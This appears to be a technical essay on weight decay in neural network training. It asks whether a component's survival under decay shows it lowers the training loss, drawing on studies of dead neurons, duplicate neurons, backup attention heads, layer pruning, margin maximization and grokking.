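Once the norm is steady, each update turns the weight vector by a roughly constant angle. Kosson and colleagues call this state rotational equilibrium. Under AdamW the predicted angle depends only on η, λ and β₁, and with the settings above it is about a tenth of a degree per step.

They measured the rotation in a ResNet-50 and in a version of GPT-2 they had modified to make every neuron's weights scale-invariant. All the scale-invariant layers in both models converged to the predicted angle. The final layer of the ResNet-50, which isn't scale-invariant, turned a little more slowly because its average gradient pushed the weights outwards and cancelled part of the decay. In an unmodified GPT-2, the angle was still often close to the prediction.

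*Learnable Multipliers* (Velikanov, Chahed and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison. It tracked the norm of a language model's output layer during training, then ran AdamW again with the same weight decay and learning rate schedule but with random numbers in place of gradients. With strong decay the two norms coincided throughout, and with weak decay they were close. The layer's norm was therefore almost the same as if the layer had learned nothing.

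Velikanov and colleagues think that this prevents a network from choosing useful weight sizes. They attached trainable multipliers, without weight decay, to the weight matrices. The multipliers did not behave like the random simulation, and the models performed better. The rows of a matrix correspond to individual neurons or other internal features, and their norms varied much more when each row and column had its own multiplier. Without multipliers, the row norms were nearly equal, which is a problem for anyone who searches for important neurons by their size, because noise and decay may have given most neurons about the same norm.

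The one exception came in runs where the researchers prevented the rest of the network from compensating for the size of the output layer, and chose settings at which noise alone would have made that layer very small. In those runs, the loss kept the layer's norm well above the noise level. So the loss can determine the size of a layer when the network badly needs a larger one.

### A large norm without any benefit

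Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of adding a consistent push to scale-invariant weights. An attention head compares a query vector from one word position with key vectors from others to determine how much information to take from each. Some models first divide each query and key by its own size, which makes the matrix that produces a head's queries scale-invariant.

The researchers trained small transformers with 17.65 million parameters, half of them with an altered gradient that treated the length of each query as a constant. Both versions compute the same output from the same weights, and in both the normalization cancels any increase in query length. But the altered gradient is computed as if longer queries would concentrate the head's attention, which would usually lower the loss.

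| | Standard gradient | Altered gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine c | 0.033 | 0.200 |
| Norm of the query matrix at the end | 8.6 | 36.5 |

From the middle of training on, the formula for R predicted the norm in the altered runs to within 10%. The norms of the key matrices, whose gradients were unaltered, differed by only about 4%. Noise and momentum alone would produce a cosine of about 0.045 at the peak learning rate, so the cosine of 0.033 in the standard runs can be explained without a push from the loss.

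The altered gradient also changed the directions of the queries and raised the loss on new text by 0.06 nats. To separate the effects, Zhang and colleagues ran another version that kept only the part of the alteration parallel to the query matrix. The matrix grew to 3.5 times its normal size, but the loss did not measurably change.

This shows that even weights kept from decaying by a consistent push can be large for no useful reason. Someone who compared the two networks by weight norm would wrongly conclude that the query matrices did much more in one than in the other. The result is consistent with the balance identity, because the extra push did not come from the true gradient.

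### Training with fixed norms

If the main effect of weight decay is to set a norm, an optimizer could set the norm directly. Wen and colleagues' method, Hyperball, does this by rescaling each attention and feed-forward matrix to its starting norm after every step. It also fixes the step length relative to that norm. In models with 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW needed 20–30% more training text to reach the same loss as Hyperball combined with Muon.

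Part of the motivation was an experiment with ordinary AdamW in which Wen and colleagues doubled the learning rate η and halved the weight decay λ, leaving ηλ unchanged. The loss curves nearly overlapped, while the norms of the query and key matrices roughly doubled, as expected if they scale with √(η/λ).

An, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training*, also found that the norm had little effect on the loss. They trained models with 600 million parameters at fixed norms that spanned a factor of ten, and perplexity, the exponential of the loss, stayed between 15.296 and 15.329. The normalization layers' trainable gains, which multiply the layers' outputs, became smaller when the fixed norm was larger.

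Fixing the norm removes the premise of the argument from weight decay. A matrix can no longer shrink, so its survival is not evidence of anything. At a stationary point under this constraint, the gradient only has to be parallel to the weights:

∇L = −μW,

where μ can be positive, negative or zero. Any part C of the matrix then has a marginal contribution of μ‖w_C‖². If μ is positive, this is the balance identity with μ in place of λ. If μ is negative, strengthening any part would raise the loss, and for a scale-invariant matrix μ is zero.

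Idle parts of a matrix can still disappear. When Hyperball takes a step at right angles to a matrix and rescales the result, the rescaling shrinks every weight by the fraction η²/2, where η is now the relative length of the step. At a relative length of 0.01, this is 0.005% per step, which is comparable to ordinary weight decay. A neuron with no gradient gets no updates to offset this shrinkage.

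The result is different if each neuron's norm is fixed separately. Kosson and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model this way, and it reached a loss of 3.18, the same as AdamW with weight decay. In such a network, a neuron that does nothing keeps its full norm throughout training.

### What the loss still has to maintain

One reply from defenders of the original argument is that noise can preserve a component only if it affects the error on at least some training examples, since decay removes components that affect none. Noise can therefore explain the survival of components whose effects on individual examples cancel out on average, although under AdamW those effects can be very small.

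Another reply is that the noise maintaining a weight vector's norm also changes its direction, while decay gradually erases the old weights. With a learning rate of η = 0.0003 and weight decay of λ = 0.1, decay alone would shrink the original weights to 37% of their size after about 33,000 steps. If the vector still points in much the same direction after far longer than that, something must keep restoring that direction.

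Under SGD, this has to be the loss. Over a long period in which the weights do not drift overall, the updates must cancel, so

average gradient = −λ × average weights.

The balance identity therefore holds between these averages, even for scale-invariant weights, where every gradient is at right angles to the weights at that moment. An example is the scale-invariant loss L = 1 − w₁/‖w‖, which is lowest when the weights point along the first axis, with noise that moves the weights back and forth between two positions.

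| Weights | Push from the loss |
|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (0.128, −0.096) |
| (3, −4) | (0.128, 0.096) |
| Average: (3, 0) | Average: (0.128, 0) |

Each push from the loss is at right angles to the current weights, but the average push points along the average weights. The pushes keep correcting the weights' direction, and together they maintain the weights. If the weights wandered at random, their long-run average would be zero, so a stable direction is better evidence of usefulness than a stable norm. The rotation speed that Kosson and colleagues measured doesn't show whether the direction is stable, because a vector can jitter around a fixed direction as fast as it can wander away from one.

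Removal effects also remain informative, because for a scale-invariant component the loss L(s) is the same at every positive scale s but can jump at s = 0. For example, setting a head's query matrix to zero makes all its attention scores equal, so the head attends equally to every unmasked position. This could raise the loss a lot even though the marginal contribution is zero, and only an experiment can determine by how much.

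Many weights are not scale-invariant, and for these the balance identity is still a meaningful condition at a stationary point. Defazio acknowledges that transformers do not strictly fit the theory of normalized layers. *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches Between a Language Model and Its Embedding Table* (2026) reports that rescaling the weights by a common factor of two changes one public model's loss on new text by 0.1 to 0.5 nats, so scale matters in that model.

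However, the output layer that Velikanov and colleagues studied was not scale-invariant either, and its norm still matched the norm that random gradients produce. A weight's size is therefore weak evidence that it lowers the loss, unless someone has also measured the consistent push on that weight after removing the effect of momentum.

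## Directions in which the loss does not change

A flat direction is a change of the weights that does not affect the training loss. One example is multiplying scale-invariant weights by a positive constant. Networks have many others, and the loss does not counteract weight decay along any of them. What happens to a useless part therefore depends on whether moving along the flat direction changes the norm of the weights.

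Multiplying a ReLU neuron's input weights by a positive number and dividing its output weights by the same number leaves the loss unchanged but changes the overall norm of the weights. Weight decay reduces that overall norm, so it makes the norms of the input and output weights equal. Some other changes that don't affect the loss can shrink weights to zero, while others keep the overall norm constant.

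### Neurons that never activate

If a ReLU neuron's total input is negative on every training example, its gradient is zero and, as noted earlier, weight decay shrinks its weights exponentially. Minibatch noise can't maintain them, because the gradient is zero on each individual example. In the two-layer network that Xu and colleagues study, the direction of the neuron's input weights also stays fixed, so the neuron stays inactive on the training examples as its weights shrink. The argument from weight decay therefore holds in this case, given enough time.

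A silent neuron can become active again if earlier layers change its inputs or if its bias is exempt from decay. Suppose the bias is exempt and equal to 1, and the weighted inputs sum to −2 on one example and to less on all the others. The total is never above −1, so the neuron is silent. Once decay has shrunk the weights to 40% of their size, the total on that one example is −0.8 + 1 = 0.2, and the neuron is active again.

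Silent neurons are common in some language models. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, ran more than 20 million tokens through OPT, a family of models with ReLU neurons. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, over 70% of the neurons never activated. The silent neurons were all in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them.

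Voita and colleagues caution that some of these neurons may respond to patterns too rare to appear in their sample. A neuron that activates on one token in 20 million could easily be missed. But with training batches of 4 million tokens, it would activate about once every five steps. That is thousands of times in the 33,000 steps that decay alone would take to shrink its weights to 37% of their size. So a neuron that never activates in the sample may still have received gradients throughout training.

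The number of inactive neurons also depends on the training method. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) adds a penalty on neurons' activity. At the recommended penalty strength, more than 30% of the neurons were inactive for an entire training step of about a million tokens.

*Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) traces another group of nearly dead neurons to Muon, an optimizer that normalizes each update matrix as a whole. When a matrix has more rows than columns, this normalization can leave some rows with persistently tiny updates. Each row holds one neuron's incoming weights, so those neurons learn slowly and contribute little, which keeps their gradients and next updates small.

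Dewulf and colleagues looked for such neurons in two publicly available models. They called a neuron dead if its share of the update was below 1% of the average and its activity was below 5% of the median for its layer. Rnj-1, which has 8.3 billion parameters, had about 5,630 dead neurons out of 524,288, nearly all in the early layers. In Laguna-XS.2, about 28% of the first layer's neurons were dead. Almost exactly the same neurons were dead on web text, mathematics and code, which suggests that they were not specialized for one kind of text. They describe this check as preliminary.

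These neurons were not completely silent, so the loss could still have a weak effect on their weights. Their near-inactivity also does not show that they were useless to the networks. When Dewulf and colleagues changed the optimizer to give every neuron an update of the same size, their own models no longer had dead neurons and reached a lower loss. Weight decay removes neurons that currently do nothing, including some that might have become useful.

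### Rotations inside attention heads

An attention head's scores depend on its query matrix W_Q and key matrix W_K only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. If R is a rotation matrix, RRᵀ is the identity matrix, so

(W_Q R)(W_K R)ᵀ = W_Q RRᵀ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ.

Rotating both matrices changes neither the loss nor the sum of squared weights, so weight decay does not favour one rotated version over another.

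*Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026) counts d(d − 1)/2 independent rotations of this kind for a head with d dimensions, and the same number for the matrices that determine what information the head copies. With d = 64, that is 2,016 for each pair of matrices. Many current models encode word positions by rotating the queries and keys. According to *GaugeQuant* (2026), this leaves only d/2 separate rotations for the query and key matrices, each within its own plane, or 32 for d = 64. The matrices that determine what the head copies still have all 2,016.

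If we treat a single dimension of a head as a component, its marginal contribution depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. Suppose a head uses only the first of two query dimensions, and the squared norms of the corresponding columns of W_Q are 4 and 0. A 45° rotation makes them 2 and 2 without changing what the head does. At a stationary point with λ = 0.1, the marginal contributions change from 0.4 and 0 to 0.2 and 0.2, so the second dimension, which was absent before, now lowers the loss. The balance identity holds in both cases.

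Weight decay can reduce the number of independent dimensions an attention head uses, whereas a rotation can't change it. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (2023) predicts that the query and key matrices lose dimensions together as decay gets stronger.

### Duplicate neurons

In the earlier network with one training example and λ = 0.1, a single neuron settled at an output of 0.9. Two neurons could share that output instead. A neuron with output p has an input weight and an output weight of √p each, so its penalty is (0.1/2) × 2p = 0.1p. The pair's total penalty is therefore 0.09 and the training loss is 0.005, however the two neurons divide the output.

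| Outputs of the two neurons | Loss without the first | Loss without the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0 | 0.500 | 0.005 |
| 0.8 and 0.1 | 0.405 | 0.020 |
| 0.45 and 0.45 | 0.151 | 0.151 |

With an even split, each copy of the neuron has a marginal contribution of 0.09, and removing either one raises the loss from 0.005 to about 0.151, so each passes both tests of usefulness. But the network needs only one of them. If someone removes either copy and multiplies the other's weights by √2, the output returns to 0.9, with the same loss and penalty as before.

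Removing both copies raises the loss by 0.495, about 1.7 times the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. These individual effects become more misleading as the number of copies grows. If 90 neurons each output 0.01, removing one raises the loss by only 0.001.

Eshima and Yamada (2026), in *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape*, calculate how many directions of constant loss remain under weight decay in two-layer ReLU networks that take a single number as input. Minimizing the regularized loss fixes only two totals: the sum of squared input weights over the neurons that respond to positive inputs, and the same sum over those that respond to negative inputs. If the number of neurons m is large enough, the set of optimal networks has 2m − 2 dimensions without weight decay (198 for 100 neurons) and m − 2 with it (98 for 100 neurons).

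Wang, Lacotte and Pilanci (2020) prove in *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Regularized Two-Layer ReLU Networks* that, for any number of inputs, neurons with the same direction and output sign can merge into one along a path on which the regularized loss stays constant. Because the loss is constant, it does not push training along that path. The equations of Xu and colleagues imply that once each neuron's input and output weights have equal norms, all the neurons in such a group grow or shrink by the same percentage, so their relative sizes do not change. This may be one reason why, as Yang and colleagues observe, ordinary training seldom reaches the sparsest solutions.

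Weight decay can even produce duplicates. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, it slowly gathered neurons into two groups. They also trained a small transformer with and without decay, and found that strong decay made rows of its query and key matrices line up. Weight decay may therefore create some of the redundancy in trained networks, rather than just being slow to remove it.

### Backup heads

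Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, study a similar problem in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads do much to raise the score of the correct name. With all heads in place, the correct name scores 2.57 higher than the other name. Removing the three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

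Gong and colleagues prove that measuring components one at a time in the intact network can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. They therefore measure the effect of removing each head both with the main heads present and without them, and look for heads whose effect is larger when the main heads are absent. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

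A completely dormant backup, one that has no effect on any training example, should not survive near convergence, because weight decay would shrink it. The backup heads in GPT-2 probably affect predictions elsewhere in the training text, or already contribute a little to the same task in the intact model.

Some apparent backups may be heads that already lower the model's preference for the correct answer in the intact model and stop doing so when the main heads are removed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much of the compensation comes from such heads. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in the larger GPT-2 XL, where certain heads lowered the margin for the correct name by 0.41. Removing the ten heads that most strongly supported the correct name reduced this effect by 0.32. That reduction accounted for a third of the total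 compensation, and increased support from other components accounted for about half.

Heads that lower the score of the correct answer look harmful on this task because it covers only sentences in which the name they suppress is right. Gupta and colleagues suggest that such heads correct for earlier layers that raise the answer's score too much. If so, the heads could lower the average loss over all the training text, as the entropy neurons probably do.

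The amount of compensation also depends on the size of the model. Gupta and colleagues removed heads that contributed 0.5 to the margin from models in the Pythia family. The 410-million-parameter model ended slightly above its original margin, while the margin of the 12-billion-parameter model fell by 0.38. A head that seems dispensable in a small model may have an indispensable counterpart in a larger one.

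### Removing whole layers

A component can also survive while barely lowering the training loss. If its squared weights sum to 0.001 and λ is 0.1, the balance identity guarantees a marginal contribution of only 0.0001. Weight decay penalizes such small weights very little, so a tiny benefit is enough to maintain the component.

Removing some entire layers from a language model does surprisingly little damage, even though each layer contains many weights. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, tested about 53,000 versions of four language models, each missing a different set of adjacent layer pairs. In each model, there were three to five pairs for which removing just one more than doubled the perplexity, raising the loss by at least 0.69 nats. These were usually the earliest layers. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) likewise found that removing one of the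 first few layers in two 80-layer models raised perplexity above 10,000.

The damage grows quickly as more layers are removed. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, removed seven of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B without retraining. Even with the best choice of layers, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 6.2 to 13.1, a loss increase of 0.74 nats. When they chose the layers to preserve reasoning instead, average accuracy on reasoning tests fell from 75.9% to 62.5%.

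A simple repair greatly reduces the damage from removing layers. Su and colleagues fitted a linear map to imitate each run of removed layers and folded it into the weights of the layer before. In a model with 27 billion parameters, removing 16 of 64 layers this way raised perplexity from 10.1 to 13.3, a 0.28-nat increase in loss, and lowered average accuracy on five tests from 72.8% to 64.9%. *SimDiff* (2026) reports keeping over 91% of LLaMA2-7B's performance at a pruning ratio of 25%.

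Outside the critical layers, removing two nearby pairs together did more damage than the sum of their separate effects. The extra damage shrank with distance and was close to zero when the pairs were more than about ten layers apart. One would expect this if neighbouring layers can partly compensate for each other's removal, as duplicate neurons can.

Which layers seem dispensable also depends on the test. When Kim and colleagues removed the seven layers of Llama 3.1 8B chosen for their small effect on reasoning questions, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose to at least 110, compared with about 13 when they chose the layers by their effect on text prediction. Conversely, layers with a small effect on the average loss can be essential for a particular kind of question. Su and colleagues tested two models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Removing the layers that mattered least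 for Wikipedia text reduced scores to between 24% and 28%, about what guessing would give, while scores stayed at 67% or 68% when a block of late layers was removed instead.

Removing even the best-chosen layers in these two studies raised perplexity, so those layers were lowering the loss, if only slightly. Being able to prune a network with little increase in loss is not evidence that the removed parts were harmful. That would require the training loss to fall without them, as the pruning research described earlier found for some neurons in image classifiers.

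### Near-perfect loss

If a network already predicts almost every training example perfectly, changing its weights in nearly any direction barely changes the loss. In Richard Ngo's post *Thoughts on gradient hacking*, Evan Hubinger, like Ngo an AI safety researcher, argues that only random drift and the inductive biases of training would then act on the model. Ngo doubts that this situation matters much, because real-world tasks are too complex for a network to perform perfectly and developers can always set harder ones.

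Weight decay is one of those biases. It can reorganize a network even when the training loss is close to zero, as it did in the modular addition networks, which began to generalize after their loss had reached that point. The training loss of language models is much further from zero, so their flat directions come mainly from symmetry and redundancy.

### Useful given the rest, or irreplaceable

Whether duplicates count against the argument depends on what "lowers the training loss" means. It could mean that removing a component while leaving everything else unchanged would raise the loss, which can be tested directly. If other components might compensate for the missing one, removing them all together shows whether their shared function lowers the loss. With the evenly split neurons, removing one raises the loss to 0.151 and removing both raises it to 0.5, so each neuron lowers the loss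 in this sense, and so does the pair.

Someone planning to shrink a network, or to explain why it needs a certain part, may instead want to know whether that part is irreplaceable. They can find out by removing it, holding its weights at zero, retraining the rest and comparing the losses. By this test neither duplicate is irreplaceable, because when one is removed, the other grows until the loss is back at 0.005.

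The answer to the second question depends on how much retraining is allowed. Su and colleagues found that even a linear repair changed which layers were best to remove. Without the repair, larger removals worked best when the layers came from two or three separate places, whereas with it the best choice was one continuous block or, more often, a block and a second run of layers elsewhere. Removing the layers chosen for a repaired model without repairing it made perplexity about four times as high on average. With enough retraining, probably very few individual neurons or heads are irreplaceable.

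The argument from weight decay applies only to the first meaning, because the balance identity describes a change to one component while the rest of the network stays fixed. The argument gives no reason to expect irreplaceable parts, since two neurons that split a computation incur the same penalty as one neuron that performs all of it.

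## Training without weight decay

If λ is zero, the balance identity becomes

w_C · ∇_C L = 0.

At a stationary point of the training loss, every component has a marginal contribution of exactly zero, even if the network depends on it, as it did on the single weight in the first worked example. Without weight decay, nothing shrinks the useless components.

In a deep network, the identity no longer gives any information about the effect of removing a component. The earlier curve with a hump at s = ¾ described a regularized loss, but without decay the same curve could describe the training loss. The component would then sit at a local minimum, and removing it would lower the training loss by 0.01.

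Without weight decay, removing a group of neurons from a trained two-layer ReLU network with squared loss still can't lower the training loss, but it may leave the loss unchanged. The loss is still convex in the group's strength c, and its slope at c = 1 is now zero, so no other strength gives a lower loss. Two neurons with the same input weights and opposite output weights can stay for ever, as can a neuron that never activates. In these networks, weight decay is necessary to remove neurons that have no effect on the loss, but not to remove neurons that raise it.

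### Norm left over from initialization

Even a useful neuron can have much larger weights than it needs. Take a ReLU neuron with output weight a and an input weight vector of length r, and let q again be its correlation with the residual. Gradient flow changes a² at the rate −2arq and r² at the same rate, so

d/dt (a² − r²) = 0.

*Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (Du, Hu and Lee, 2018) proves that, under gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps), the difference between the squared norms of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights stays constant. This holds for every hidden neuron in a ReLU network of any depth, with any differentiable loss. Summing over the neurons in a layer shows that the difference between the squared norms of neighbouring layers also stays constant. Common initializations make these differences small, which may be why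 trained layers tend to have similar norms.

If the starting imbalance is large, it stays large. Suppose a network has one neuron and one training example with x = 1 and y = 1, and that the input weight starts at 3 and the output weight at 0.1. Gradient flow ends with weights of about 3.02 and 0.33, whose product is 1, so the training loss is zero. The squared weights sum to 9.2. A neuron with both weights equal to 1 computes the same output with a sum of 2, so the other 7.2 does not lower the loss. Xu and colleagues showed that with decay, the imbalance would shrink as e^(−2λt). At λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1, 99% of it would be gone after about 230 steps.

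Real training takes finite steps, which reduce the imbalance slightly. In this example, each step of gradient descent multiplies it by 1 − η²e², where η is the learning rate and e is the current residual. *On Regularization of Gradient Descent, Layer Imbalance and Flat Minima* (Ginsburg, 2020) derives the same effect for linear networks with one weight per layer, and notes that the imbalance may stay large if the loss falls too quickly. With a learning rate of 0.1, the neuron in this example loses only 0.5% of its imbalance before it fits the data.

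### Minibatch noise and large learning rates

Minibatch noise can keep the residual from settling at zero, so the imbalance keeps shrinking. Ginsburg shows that the imbalance tends to zero under some assumptions about the noise and the learning rate. This makes the layers' norms equal, but doesn't by itself weaken an unneeded neuron.

Noise may also act more like a penalty on weights. D’Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, conjecture that SGD behaves on average as if the loss had an extra term, ησ²‖J‖². Here σ is the scale of the noise, and ‖J‖² adds up the squared derivatives of the network's output with respect to every weight, averaged over the training data. In a two-layer ReLU network, a neuron with input weights v contributes

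(v · x)² + a²‖x‖²

to this sum for each input x that activates it. The contribution grows with the square of the neuron's weights, just as an L2 penalty does. If the loss and this term were in balance, with σ held constant, the neuron's marginal contribution would be 2ησ² times its average share of the sum. So noise can penalize each neuron separately.

But a neuron that no training example activates gets none of this noise, so it doesn't shrink. The shrinking effect also weakens as the network fits its training data, because the minibatch gradients shrink with the errors. In experiments on a ResNet-18, D'Angelo and colleagues found that the noise nearly vanished when the product of learning rate and decay was small. They think weight decay matters in image classifiers largely because it stops the weights from growing and the loss from reaching zero, which maintains the noise. The noise is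 therefore most effective at shrinking neurons when training also uses weight decay.

Large learning rates limit the weights in a different way. If the loss along some direction is ½hw², each step at learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηh, so the steps grow when the curvature h exceeds 2/η. Gradient descent often pushes a network's sharpness, the largest curvature in any direction, up to about 2/η and keeps it near there. The lopsided neuron has a sharpness of 9.2, so training can settle on it at a learning rate of 0.1, where the limit is 20, but not at 0.3, where the limit is 6.7.

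This caps the network as a whole rather than penalizing each component. With several active neurons and the same single example, the sharpness at zero loss is the sum of their squared weights, so a pair of neurons that cancel each other can survive as long as the total stays below 2/η. Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, found that weight decay can lower the level at which the sharpness settles. In a fully connected network with a learning rate of 0.02, the sharpness settled at about 80 instead of 100 when the decay coefficient was 0.02.

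### Margin maximization

For some classifiers, gradient descent produces a balance like the one from weight decay without any penalty. Suppose that each label yᵢ is 1 or −1 and that the sign of the output f(w; x) is the network's answer. The margin on example i is

qᵢ = yᵢ f(w; xᵢ),

which is positive if the answer is right. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, study losses such as Σ e^(−qᵢ), which fall exponentially as the margins grow. Their networks are homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^K for some fixed K, as in a ReLU network with K layers and no biases.

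Once such a network gets every training example right, making all its weights larger always lowers the loss. There is no stationary point to reach, so the norm grows without limit while the loss approaches zero. Lyu and Li ask which direction the weights point in as they grow. They prove that any direction the weights approach satisfies the first-order (KKT) conditions of this problem:

minimize ½‖w‖² subject to qᵢ(w) ≥ 1 for every example.

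After suitable rescaling, there are then numbers αᵢ ≥ 0 such that

w = Σ αᵢ ∇qᵢ(w),

where αᵢ is zero for every example whose margin is above 1. Taking the inner product with the weights of a component gives

‖w_C‖² = Σ αᵢ (w_C · ∇_C qᵢ).

This has the same form as the balance identity. The right side is the rate at which a weighted sum of the margins, taken over only the examples with the smallest margin, rises as the component grows. This rate is positive for every component with nonzero weights. So in the limit, slightly strengthening any surviving component helps with the hardest training examples, even though λ is zero.

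Useless parts disappear from this limit because the rest of the network outgrows them. An idle neuron keeps its weights, and an unbalanced neuron keeps the difference a² − r², but both tend to zero as a share of the total norm. Scaling all the weights together doesn't change a homogeneous classifier's answers, so only the weights' relative sizes matter.

The rest of the network takes a very long time to outgrow idle neurons. Lyu and Li prove that, at a constant learning rate, the norm grows like (log t)^(1/K), where t is the training time. For two layers, K = 2, so the squared norm grows like log t. An idle neuron's share of the squared norm therefore falls to a tenth of its earlier value only when log t becomes about ten times as large, for example when training goes from 1,000 steps to roughly 10³⁰. Raising the learning rate as the loss falls speeds this up greatly. In a test on handwritten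 digits, the smallest margin relative to the size of the weights reached about 0.0012 after 10,000 epochs this way, compared with 0.00018 at a constant rate.

Computer arithmetic may stop the process early. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) points out that in standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding anything smaller than about 10⁻⁷ to 1 gives exactly 1. When the logit of the right answer exceeds the others by about 16, their exponentials fall below this limit relative to the right answer's. The computed loss on that example is then exactly zero, and the right answer's logit no longer receives a gradient.

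The theorem also has conditions that few large networks meet. Biases, residual connections and normalization layers generally break homogeneity. Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues (2022), in *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extend the result to many such networks, but find that gradient flow then minimizes a norm that gives more weight to a subset of the parameters, so the identity need not hold for every component. For ReLU networks, Lyu and Li's proof covers only gradient flow, not training with finite steps.

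Language models also don't meet the requirement that the network get every training example right. The same few words can continue differently in two documents, and no network can give both continuations a probability near 1. Margin maximization is therefore a good substitute for weight decay in some small classifiers trained for a very long time, but not in language models.

### Grokking without weight decay

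If weight decay were the only thing that removed memorizing parts, one might expect networks without it never to grok. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, prove that they can, using a model simple enough to solve. Each input has one core feature x₁, equal to the label times a small number ε, and d nuisance features z, which are random noise. The output is

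f(x) = uvx₁ + w · z.

In a finite training set, some nuisance features match the labels by chance, so the network can memorize the labels through the weights w. These weights adjust quickly, while u and v grow slowly because the core feature is small.

If there are fewer nuisance features than training examples, the nuisance weights w can't fit all the labels on their own. The remaining error keeps strengthening uv, the weight on the core feature. As the core feature accounts for more of the labels, the gradient of the loss pushes w back to zero. With 400 examples, 360 nuisance features and ε = 0.01, test accuracy rose late in training and reached 100% without weight decay. Halving ε roughly doubles the delay before this rise.

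However, when there are more nuisance features than training examples, the nuisance weights can fit every label. The gradient then vanishes, so without decay these weights remain permanently. If the core feature started out weak, test accuracy is near chance. Whether useless weights disappear therefore depends on whether the network can reach zero loss while keeping them.

Adding decay can remove the useful part of the network. In the run with n = 400 examples, the core feature's final contribution to the output should be about 1 − λ/(ε(1 − d/n)), or zero if this is negative. At λ = 0.001, the predicted contribution is zero. The core feature predicts every label perfectly, but it is so small that using it takes large weights, which decay penalizes.

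Networks trained on modular arithmetic give mixed results.

- *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports that a network with 12,000 parameters generalized in 20% of runs without decay, 90% at a decay of 0.1 and none at 1.
- In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026), networks without decay generalized slowly after a long period of overfitting, while all those with decay did so within 6,000 steps.
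- Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, found almost no grokking below a critical strength of decay, in transformers with up to 85 million parameters.

Decay makes grokking faster and more reliable in these settings, but the numerical problem Prieto and colleagues describe may explain some of the failures to grok without it. They trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113, using 40% of the pairs and no decay. With the usual loss, accuracy on new pairs stayed at chance. With larger training sets, accuracy began to rise, then stopped when the computed loss on many examples became exactly zero. Accuracy stopped rising later with 64-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones.

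They then replaced the exponential in the loss with a function that grows much more slowly, equal to x + 1 for positive logits and 1/(1 − x) for negative ones. The network grokked without decay, and its weight norm rose substantially. *When Data Falls Short* also reported grokking without decay as the weight norm rose, and presents this as evidence against the view that generalization requires a cleanup phase driven by decay.

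A rise in accuracy on new pairs doesn't establish that the memorizing parts are gone, because they may remain at full size while the generalizing circuit outgrows them. Prieto and colleagues looked at the output weights of a network that had grokked without weight decay and found them concentrated at a few frequencies, much as in networks trained with decay. They describe this check as very superficial, and it did not measure any component's contribution to the loss.

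The paper's other method also restores the balance identity, by removing from each gradient the part that points along the weights, which mostly scales up the logits. Training can then stop only where the full gradient is parallel to the weights, as in networks with fixed norms. If making all the weights larger would still lower the loss at that point, every surviving component has a positive marginal contribution. On one task, a network trained this way reached 100% accuracy on new pairs within 400 steps, with no weight decay and no initial period of overfitting.

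### What decay does in large-scale training

D'Angelo and colleagues argue that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer" in modern deep learning, although they write "seldom" instead of "never" in their conclusion. In their view, it helps by changing the course of training. Three of their ResNet-18 runs differed in the learning rate during the first half of training. They ended with the same training loss and weight norm, and therefore the same regularized loss, but had different error rates on new images.

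In language-model experiments on GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, runs with weight decay of λ = 0.1 or 0.3 ended with a lower training loss than runs without decay. The researchers attribute this to the effective learning rate, η/‖w‖, which measures how large the steps are relative to the weights. Decay keeps the weights small, so the effective rate stays higher. When they trained without decay but adjusted η to give the same effective rate, the loss followed the same curve as with decay throughout training. This worked only with 32-bit numbers, because training diverged in a common 16-bit format.

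This is consistent with the balance identity, which describes where training stops, not why decay is useful. This also suggests that some networks may lose their idle parts even without decay. For example, an idle neuron may be in a layer whose weights are scale-invariant as a whole. Decay shrinks the neuron while the layer keeps its norm. If decay is removed and the learning rate is raised to match, the neuron's weights stay the same while the layer grows. The neuron's share of the layer falls equally fast in both cases, and only that share affects the output. Without decay but with an ordinary learning rate schedule, the layer grows more slowly and the neuron keeps a larger share.

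### Parameters and training stages without decay

A network trained with weight decay may not apply it to every parameter. Biases are often exempt, as Kosson and colleagues noted, and Velikanov and colleagues did not decay their multipliers. For these parameters, the balance identity applies with λ = 0, so their size is not evidence that they are useful.

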